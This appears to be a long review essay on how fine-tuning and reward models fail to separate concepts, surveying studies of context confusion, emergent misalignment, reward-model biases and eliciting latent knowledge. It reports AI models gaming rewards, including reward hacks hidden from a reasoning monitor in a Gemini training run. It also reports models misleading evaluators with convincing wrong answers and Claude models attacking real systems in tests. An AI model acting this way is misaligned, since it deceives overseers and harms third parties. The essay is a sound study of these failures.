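These were versions of GPT-3. Current models are far more capable and are better at filling in what people leave unsaid. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models building instructions that left out details a cooperative listener could infer. Without being shown any examples, the models filled the gaps as a person would in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases, respectively. Both models and people were less certain when the speaker always spoke literally.

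Some of this similarity may extend to more abstract rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found a close match between people's guesses and those of a fine-tuned language model on 112 rules. But the fine-tuning may account for much of the match, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining alone.

Larger models still need contrast cases. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters on two tasks. Prompts whose examples pointed to one rule consistently produced higher accuracy than prompts whose examples fit several, and the advantage generally grew with the number of examples. If pretraining had already settled which rule people meant, both kinds of prompt should have produced about the same accuracy.

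A model can also settle a question too readily. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers removed information from short programming tasks and had several models write ten programs for each. On average, the programs disagreed 2.79 times as much as those written for the complete tasks. But all ten programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test, so checking for disagreement would not have revealed that these tasks were ambiguous. Even with up to 25 samples, the models often didn't produce the interpretation the task's designers intended.

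Fine-tuning has this problem too. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) introduces AmbiMath, a set of training examples that fit more than one rule. Adding a plain-language description of the task as an extra training signal helped models learn the intended rule. Like Si and colleagues' descriptive labels, the description lets training draw on what the model already learned from text, provided someone knows which distinction to describe.

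The choice of pretraining text also matters. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) took models pretrained on balanced and imbalanced mixtures of text and fine-tuned both kinds only on examples of good behaviour. Both almost never misbehaved when they wrote freely, but the models from the imbalanced mixture misbehaved less on prompts designed to trigger the unwanted rule. The same fine-tuning had therefore left different rules in place, depending on the pretraining mixture.

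### Contrasts that people write down

Next-word prediction rewards a model for drawing a distinction when it affects which words come next. Grammatical distinctions do so in nearly every sentence, and differences in sentiment often do. Flattery and manipulation are also common subjects in human text. A story in which an adviser flatters a king usually continues differently from one in which the adviser warns him, so a model that can tell them apart will predict the continuation better. Next-word prediction can push a model to represent truth for a similar reason. A pretrained model therefore probably begins post-training with these concepts already separate. This may lead it to learn the intended concept over another that fits the post-training data equally well, or at least make a few contrast cases enough to do so, but the toxicity result is a reason not to assume that it will.

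Text is less likely to supply contrasts that people rarely put into words. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why, so the notes may read the same as they would for a stable patient. Successful manipulation often leaves the same written record as honest persuasion, because the person it worked on reports only a change of mind. Observers and novelists describe manipulation from the outside, so a model should have the concept, but it may not distinguish particular cases that look alike to everyone who writes about them. The Othello models tended to group different positions together when the same moves could follow, and a language model may do the same with situations that people describe in the same words. This is an inference from other experiments, and researchers would need to test it on contrasts that they can observe but that writers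 seldom mention.

Cases beyond human experience are harder still. Molecular smiley faces are no longer a good test, because Yudkowsky's essay and years of discussion about it are now on the internet. A model that refuses to count them as smiles may only be repeating what it has read. Philosophers have written a great deal about other strange cases, such as what someone owes to two identical copies of a person, but they disagree, so their writing gives a model several possible boundaries without establishing which one people would accept. When nobody has imagined a case, there is no existing human judgement about it to learn. Extending a concept to such a case, which Armstrong calls concept extrapolation, therefore partly means deciding what the concept should be.

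## Can fine-tuning merge concepts a model could already tell apart?

Pretraining probably teaches a language model many of the distinctions that matter for alignment, but further training can stop the model from acting on them. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) showed with four small open models that this can happen even when every new example is acceptable. They call it "context confusion" when a model learns a behaviour where it is appropriate and repeats it where it isn't.

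### Good advice in the wrong context

Scientists should usually keep their raw data so that others can check the results, but a company shouldn't keep everything its app records about its users. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write 1,000 questions and answers about data that people should keep or share, and 1,000 test questions about data that needs more care. In one training example, a wildlife survey should preserve the background noise in its recordings because better software might later pick out faint animal calls. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before it preserves background noise from people's homes.

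They built two other pairs of datasets the same way. In one, they trained models on choosing animals by sex for farming and breeding, then tested them on the equal treatment of people, for example in hiring. In the other, they trained models on factual accounts of dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, then tested them on questions about people's physical safety.

The research examples fit both "keep research data" and "keep data", and there is no contrasting example to separate the two rules. The CoinRun agent's training also fit two rules, but that agent started with no knowledge of coins. Before fine-tuning, the language models already followed the narrower rule, since at most 2.4% of their answers to the privacy questions were misaligned.

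Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored every answer for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers scoring 70 or more as misaligned. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after fine-tuning on the matching examples, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
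| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The effect was large but incomplete, since even the worst-affected model answered about half of the gender-equality questions acceptably. The evidence on physical safety is weaker, because the Llama models did badly on those questions from the start and got only about six points worse.

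Some of the misaligned advice was fairly mild. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's advice to the smart-home service was to obtain explicit consent. After fine-tuning, its advice was to preserve the raw recordings, partly because background noise can reveal when people are at home. The new advice still included some privacy protection, since it recommended keeping the archive under the homeowner's control.

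The exact percentages depend on the judge. Bakman and colleagues found the same pattern with cut-offs from 50 to 90, but varying the cut-off doesn't test whether the scores match human judgement. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar automatic judge with human scores for 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6. That is good enough to detect a rise from 3% to 51%, but not to conclude much from a difference of a few points.

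The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers mostly in contexts that matched their training data. Models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers to 3.6–8.9% of the privacy questions, well below the rates for models trained on research data. On a general test of misalignment, no fine-tuned model exceeded 2%, so a developer who ran only general tests could easily miss the problem.

Shared wording explains part of the effect. Bakman and colleagues rewrote the privacy questions in different words, and in another version removed the 20 words or word fragments that most encouraged the misaligned answers. Both changes lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but it stayed well above that of the original models.

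They also looked for context confusion in Dolly, a public dataset of instructions and answers that wasn't written for this purpose. They selected 391 examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. A matching test question asked which job applicants to avoid if one doesn't want an unreliable employee, with options such as "older applicant" and "disabled applicant". Training on the selected examples produced more misaligned answers than training on 391 random Dolly examples. This makes it more credible that the effect occurs outside synthetic training data, although the test questions were still synthetic. A developer who used all of Dolly would also dilute the selected examples with many others.

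### Fifty examples against four thousand

Developers often mix safety examples into fine-tuning data to preserve a model's good behaviour. Bakman and colleagues added 500 to 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 examples about research data. Misaligned answers to the privacy questions remained common, and adding more safety examples didn't reliably reduce them.

Just 50 acceptable answers from the privacy context brought the rate back to that of the original models. For gender equality, 25 were enough. For physical safety, the Qwen models needed 50 and the Llama models only 10, perhaps because fine-tuning had damaged the Llama models less. Fifty examples made up less than 5% of the training set, compared with 80% for the 4,000 general ones. Most of the general examples probably had no bearing on when a company should keep its users' data, so they did little to settle the choice between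 "keep research data" and "keep data".

Small corrective datasets can look more effective than they are. In Rao, Gong and colleagues' *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a model that had learned to give reckless financial advice seemed to recover after 40 examples of good advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. In the privacy experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the original training answers and the corrective ones, so a large difference in style is less likely. A comparison with answers of equal length would still be useful.

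A developer also has to know which context needs the examples. Someone who fine-tunes a model on wildlife surveys has no obvious reason to test it on smart homes.

### Why similar questions change together

Bakman and colleagues think the behaviour spreads because questions about the two contexts produce similar activations. Suppose one layer turns a question's activations, h, into hW, where W is a table of weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW, the output changes by hΔW, so questions with similar activations tend to have their outputs changed in similar ways.

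A toy example shows how fine-tuning could override a distinction without erasing it. Suppose a model represents a question about keeping research data as (1, 0.1) and a question about keeping app data as (1, −0.1). The first number indicates the shared topic, keeping data, and the second indicates the context. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and recommends keeping the data if the total is positive.

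| Weights | Research question | App question |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning: 0 and 10 | 1 | −1 |
| After research examples only: 2 and 10.2 | 3.02 | 0.98 |
| After adding contrast cases: 1 and 20 | 3 | −1 |

Training on the research question alone changes the weights in proportion to (1, 0.1), so nearly all of the change comes from the first number, which the two questions share. The model then recommends keeping both kinds of data, even though the second number still distinguishes them. Adding contrast cases makes the training rely on the second number instead.

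In the real models, Bakman and colleagues compared activations at the end of each question. Before fine-tuning, research questions were almost as similar to app questions as they were to each other. Fine-tuning also shifted both kinds in similar directions. Yet the original models answered the two kinds differently, so a difference that looks small in the activations must have had a large effect on the answers. Lampinen and colleagues found the same in their small networks, where a property that explained little of the variance controlled one of the outputs.

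The researchers then calculated the average shift in the training questions and applied it to the test questions in the original model, without fine-tuning. This produced more misaligned answers than a random shift, which suggests the average shift helps cause the behaviour.

They also tried to prevent the behaviour from spreading. While fine-tuning on the training questions, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average activations at every layer, which made the two sets less alike. This substantially reduced misaligned answers in most settings. The models still learned most of the training data. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with a fall to 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning.

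This supports the proposed mechanism but leaves other explanations open. The models learned the training behaviour slightly less well, which could account for some of the improvement. The subtraction was also present only in training, so the models may have learned to treat it as a cue for the new behaviour. Subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size would help test this.

### Has the model lost the distinction?

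In the toy example, the concepts merge in behaviour but not in the representation, and there is some evidence that the same is true of the real models. When Bakman and colleagues put between 2 and 32 acceptable answers to other privacy questions in the prompt, the fine-tuned models gave barely more misaligned answers than the original models. The examples didn't change the weights, so the fine-tuned models could still produce appropriate answers. But they may only have copied the caution in the examples, without using the difference between the contexts. An instruction to distinguish carefully between contexts reduced misaligned answers to the privacy questions by at most six percentage points, and sometimes increased them on the other tasks.

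*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers wrote two versions of 3,000 office tasks. In one, the assistant freely used any emails and files that would help, while in the other it did the tasks equally well but asked for permission first. They trained models on one version or the other, then tested them on PrivacyLens, where an assistant must judge whether to share personal information. Training on the first version cut accuracy by an average of 70% of its original value, while training on the second cut it by less than 1.5%.

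Some ordinary datasets also reduced accuracy. Emotional conversations reduced it by 20–24% in the two models tested, and code that printed its internal variables reduced it by 19–20%. Mathematics problems made almost no difference. Goel and colleagues attribute the drops to a conflict between helpfulness and privacy, whereas Bakman and colleagues suggest that this may be a special case of context confusion. The code result seems easier to explain as a habit of disclosure that spread to a new context.

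Goel and colleagues also trained models to use information freely only when the prompt began with a special marker. These models protected privacy without the marker and leaked more with it. Separately, they mixed the two versions of the office tasks half and half, with no marker to distinguish them, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still fell by 65%. Models can therefore keep both behaviours if the training examples show when to use each one, but examples of careful behaviour help much less without that information.

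Goel and colleagues' analysis of Llama-3-8B's activations seems to support the opposite conclusion. They calculated the average difference between activations for safe and leaky answers, before and after fine-tuning. The two differences diverged in the later layers and pointed in roughly opposite directions in the last one, with a cosine similarity of −0.75 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). The equivalent measure for common-sense questions hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's representation of privacy.

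But this reversal isn't evidence of a merger, because a model that no longer distinguished safe from leaky answers should show no consistent difference between them. The last layer's activations may also largely reflect the model's new preference for leaking, since that layer is so close to the output. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the fine-tuned model to separate contexts where sharing is appropriate from similarly worded ones where it isn't.

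### Insecure code and a reason for writing it

Context confusion resembles emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area leads it to behave badly in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to give users insecure code without being asked to and without warning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

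In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security course. Training on these examples didn't lead to broad misconduct in the original tests. Since the answers were identical, the difference must have come from the requests. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a legitimate request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious, so training is less likely to change the model's general behaviour. The paper uses the same idea as a remedy, adding instructions to the training data that ask for the unwanted behaviour.

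Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misconduct from the control models on the standard questions. But when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the prompt stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. The teaching requests had apparently confined the misconduct to prompts that resembled them, at least in GPT-4.1. The corresponding rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

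Context confusion differs from emergent misalignment more clearly in how far the misconduct spreads than in whether the training examples are acceptable. Bakman and colleagues distinguish the two partly because their own training examples are acceptable, unlike the insecure code that can cause emergent misalignment. But Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with harmless examples of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

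Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 varied prompts. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that training and test prompts with more overlap in their activations tended to shift in more similar ways. Emergent misalignment may therefore be broad partly because many prompts resemble the training data in the model's activations, even when people see little connection.

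Another proposed difference from earlier work on emergent misalignment is less convincing. Bakman and colleagues found that misaligned answers in their three contexts corresponded to nearly unrelated directions in the activations, whereas the earlier work had found similar directions across datasets. But Li and colleagues found that in one model, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of only −0.04, compared with 0.77 for medical and financial advice. The earlier similarity may have come partly from comparing datasets in which people ask for advice.

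### When a model misses the "not"

A model can also learn a statement without learning how the surrounding text qualifies it. In one such case, which Mayne and colleagues (2026) call Negation Neglect, models trained on documents that mark a claim as false can become more likely to treat it as true. The models apparently learn the claim more readily than the correction, even though these documents, unlike the examples about research data, supply the distinction.

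Dubiński and colleagues found something similar with instructions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models nearly always claimed to be Hitler when given the instruction and almost never did without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also often led them to claim to be Hitler, although the results varied a great deal between training runs.

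*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context for unwanted behaviour. The instruction containing this token often triggered the behaviour even when it was negated. The models had learned a boundary, but it depended more on which words the instruction contained than on what it meant.

### Real systems and simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no single root cause, but suggests that models may be too ready to conclude that they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. A lack of contrast between simulated and real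 systems in training could therefore explain some of the evidence, though Anthropic doesn't trace the incidents to it. Claude Mythos 5, however, could often recognise signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed it the outputs from its incident one at a time, it judged 79% of them to come from real systems, compared with about 1% during the incident. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't clearly change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack, so a failure to distinguish simulated from real systems can't explain that incident.

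## What do human ratings and other training signals fail to tell apart?

Most of the fine-tuning examples so far were complete answers for a model to imitate. Developers also train assistants on people's choices between two answers. A choice shows which answer someone preferred but not why, so any difference between the answers could be the reason.

### Turning choices into scores

To train a reward model, developers show people a prompt with two answers, A and B, and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952 turns the two scores into a probability:

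P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring option an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

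Suppose a reward model scores each answer as a × helps + b × pleases, where "helps" and "pleases" are each 1 or 0. If the preferred answer in every training pair both helps and pleases, and the other does neither, the preferred answer always scores a + b higher. The table shows three reward models that fit such data equally well. The last column applies them to a new pair, in which one answer accurately warns that a business plan will fail and the other warmly praises the plan.

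| a (helping) | b (pleasing) | Probability of choosing "both" over "neither" | Probability of choosing the warning over the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

A million more pairs of the first kind would give a more precise estimate of a + b but wouldn't show how much of the sum is a and how much is b. The contrast also has to occur within a pair. A dataset could contain thousands of blunt, helpful answers and still not separate a from b if each one were paired with an unhelpful answer that was blunter by the same amount.

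Something other than the data then has to divide the credit between pleasing and helping. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a linear layer that turns its activations into a score. Suppose only this layer learns, starting from zero, and the activations carry pleasing three times as strongly as helping. Each training step changes the weight on pleasing three times as much, and that weight then multiplies a number three times as large, so pleasing gets nine times the credit. Of a two-point lead, 1.8 points come from pleasing and 0.2 from helping, and the probability of choosing the warning over the praise is only 17%. Real training usually changes the other layers too, so this example only illustrates how a feature that is easy to read from the activations can get most of the credit when the data don't favor either feature.

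### Length, confidence and agreement

In real preference data, length, confidence and agreement with the user tend to accompany quality. A complete answer often needs more words, people who know a subject often sound confident, and users are often right, so a correct answer will often agree with them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such features carry some information about quality and correlate with one another. People reward these features even when quality is missing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic (telling users what they wanted to hear).

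Reward models built on recent language models still pick up these cues. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, trained one in the standard way from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it chose the better answer in 91.3% of easy pairs but only 41.3% of hard ones, where surface features are a less reliable guide to quality. Random guessing would score 50%. A version with twice as many parameters scored 90.3% on the easy pairs and improved to 49.8% on the hard ones, which is still no better than chance.

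The direction of a bias can depend on the data. Reward models for general conversation tend to score longer answers higher, but *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several reward models for mathematics scored longer solutions lower.

The same researchers also added a cue to a public dataset of conversations, inserting the opening "Sure, here is the response:" into 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data, then tested them on pairs where each answer had a 30% chance of getting the opening, whether or not it was the better one. A standard reward model chose correctly in 59.2% of these pairs, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on the original data.

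Looking only for the opening would have worked well in training. If the researchers added the openings independently, only the preferred answer had one in 64% of training pairs, only the rejected answer had one in 4%, and both or neither had one in the other 32%. A rule that chose the answer with the opening, and guessed when both or neither had one, would be right 80% of the time. The standard model scored lower than that on the original test by reading the answers. On the altered test, a model that followed the opening whenever only one answer had it, and otherwise judged as well as before, would score about 62%. The actual score was slightly lower, so the model did about as badly as if it had relied completely on the opening.

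Yang and colleagues call this a test of sycophancy, but the opening phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything. The experiment shows that a reward model will learn to reward an empty phrase if it predicts people's choices well enough. The setup also favored this result, because the reward models began from a language model that the researchers had already trained to use the phrase.

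Some reward models also change which answer they prefer when only the wording changes. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. The reward model first preferred an answer that suggested other ways to cope with stress over one that was glad the user enjoyed drinking. After GPT-4o reworded both answers without changing their meaning, the model preferred the one that was glad about the drinking. In other cases, adding a warning to the better answer and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe was enough to reverse the preference. The researchers searched for wordings that would do this, so these cases don't show how often the weakness affects ordinary answers.

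Because the features are correlated, correcting for one can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with a published reward model and a penalty for every extra word or word fragment. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions but didn't change on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the change. One plausible reason is that caveats make answers longer, so the penalty discouraged them.

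An ordinary benchmark for reward models would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the collection is known, because the assistant will write answers that aren't in it. To find out, developers have to examine what the assistant writes after training on the corrected reward, and measure several features at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none had been reported with enough evidence to show that it worked.

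### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Eisenstein and colleagues showed a related problem in 2023 by repeating D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with reward models. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from five random starting points and fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. Their scores on held-out pairs were nearly identical. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4% when choosing between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

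The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 16 new answers. At every size, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. All the reward models had learned from the same preferences, but those that shared their pretraining agreed more. Pretraining therefore affected choices that the preferences did not determine. Disagreement grew when the researchers trained an assistant to score well on one of the reward models, because the assistant's answers became less like the ones people had compared.

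Averaging several reward models, in the hope that their errors would cancel, helped. With a single reward model, the chosen summaries beat the original system's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that had the same pretraining, and to 90% with five that had different pretraining.

But most or all of the reward models shared some errors. An assistant trained to be helpful gave roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the model was trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details contains fewer mistakes. Agreement between reward models therefore doesn't show that the training signal can tell two concepts apart.

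The lists were especially hard to anticipate because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the assistant towards answers unlike any that people had compared, and that all the reward models made the same mistake on those answers.

A small error in the scores can also have a large effect on the assistant. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the ideal result of such training has a simple formula:

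new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and lists score 0.24 points more than equally good answers in other formats. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a slight preference, equivalent to choosing the list 56% of the time. Yet it multiplies the odds of a list by e^2.4, or about 11, which takes lists from 8% of answers to about 49%. A test that only asks which answer scores higher can miss this, because two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different assistants.

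These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and methods have since changed. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later ensembles that save computation by sharing most of one network or averaging several models' weights. But Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that reward models built on the same pretrained network will share many errors.

### When people choose the wrong answer

Now suppose that people do compare the warning with the praise, and choose the praise 70% of the time. They also choose an answer that both helps and pleases over one that does neither 95% of the time. To fit these choices, a − b must be about −0.85 and a + b about 2.94, so helping is worth 1.05 points and pleasing 1.90. The tie is gone because the data now determine both numbers, but they are the wrong numbers for anyone who wants a helpful assistant, since pleasing counts for more than helping.

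Wen and colleagues tested how this kind of misdirected signal affects an assistant and the people who check its work. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students who knew the programming language well had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

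The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts matched another's.

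The table compares the evaluators' performance before and after this training. The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
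| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up making more errors than if they had tossed a coin. They used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

The trained models' wrong outputs were harder to catch. Their arguments contained contradictions less often and used more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt at the same problem.

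The programming reward is the clearest example of the fault. It gave full marks to programs that passed two easy tests but failed harder ones, which are contrast cases between working and appearing to work. A model could also have earned full marks by writing only correct programs, but passing two easy tests is much easier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. The fault was therefore in what the reward measured, not in reinforcement learning itself.

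It is less clear whether the models represented the difference between a correct program and a merely convincing one. Wen and colleagues tried a probe based on a method that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), but the probe did little better than chance on their models' faulty programs. A model trained to sabotage code when it sees a signal may have an internal state that a probe can find, while a model that learned from a flawed reward may have nothing similar. The models may still have represented the difference, since a probe can miss information that is there.

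These models had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants or to more careful checking. But a more capable model can also write more convincing wrong answers, and developers who check a few outputs by hand could be misled as the evaluators were.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Automatic training signals can have the same fault. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it to look for misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning.

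Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of hacks became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

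If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with no mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number with some mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop may therefore mostly reflect the model writing less about each hack, though the report's measures differ too much to be sure.

A model could escape the penalty either by avoiding a shortcut or by not mentioning it, and leaving out a few words is probably easier than solving a hard problem properly. At the start of training, about one shortcut in nine already went unmentioned, so the run did include cases where the two behaviours differed. If unmentioned shortcuts escaped the penalty and still earned the reward for the task, the training signal favoured not mentioning shortcuts over avoiding them.

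Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the decline. The original run was small and did not contribute to any released Google model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty removes the model's incentive to stop mentioning hacks, but training still needs a signal that can be used to detect a hack from the solution alone.

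## Do language models separate what is true from what merely sounds right?

Human ratings can reward truth only where people can recognise it. The evaluators who approved faulty programs made mistakes, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why part of the problem would remain even if they had made none.

### Two reporters that agree in training

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI controls the machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI looks for actions whose video they would approve. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would look as good on camera as one that keeps the real one safe. But the predictor could hardly get that video right without somehow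 inferring that the swap would happen.

To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. People would train it on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers. At least two kinds of reporter would score perfectly on these cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

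| What happens | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief replaces it with a convincing fake | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't supply that example because they would label it incorrectly. If they also mislabel some of the training examples, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, so training favors the human simulator instead of leaving the two tied. The human simulator might be especially easy for a language model to learn, since pretraining already teaches the model to predict what people write.

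Christiano and colleagues look for better labels in three ways, and describe how each could fail:

- One person plans the tampering and then labels the video for the others. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses a person could think of, and the planner exploits the ninth. A reporter that copies an ordinary onlooker would miss it. But one that simulates an extremely thorough onlooker, who checks all 100, would match every label and still miss tampering based on physics that nobody knows.
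- AI assistants teach people new science, so that they can label harder cases. Training a network may still be a cheaper way to acquire knowledge than any science people can follow, which would leave the predictor ahead of them.
- People adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they can't use it to say where the diamond is.

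Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider worst cases, and reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that better labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would usually produce a dishonest one. They conclude that developers also need something that favours the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

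*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into theorems about an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every AI that always earns the highest possible reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable AIs may produce either an honest one or a simulator. The "impossibility" is that such a method can't guarantee an honest AI. The result doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't apply to methods that favor the honest AI, for example through a helpful inductive bias or a check on its activations.

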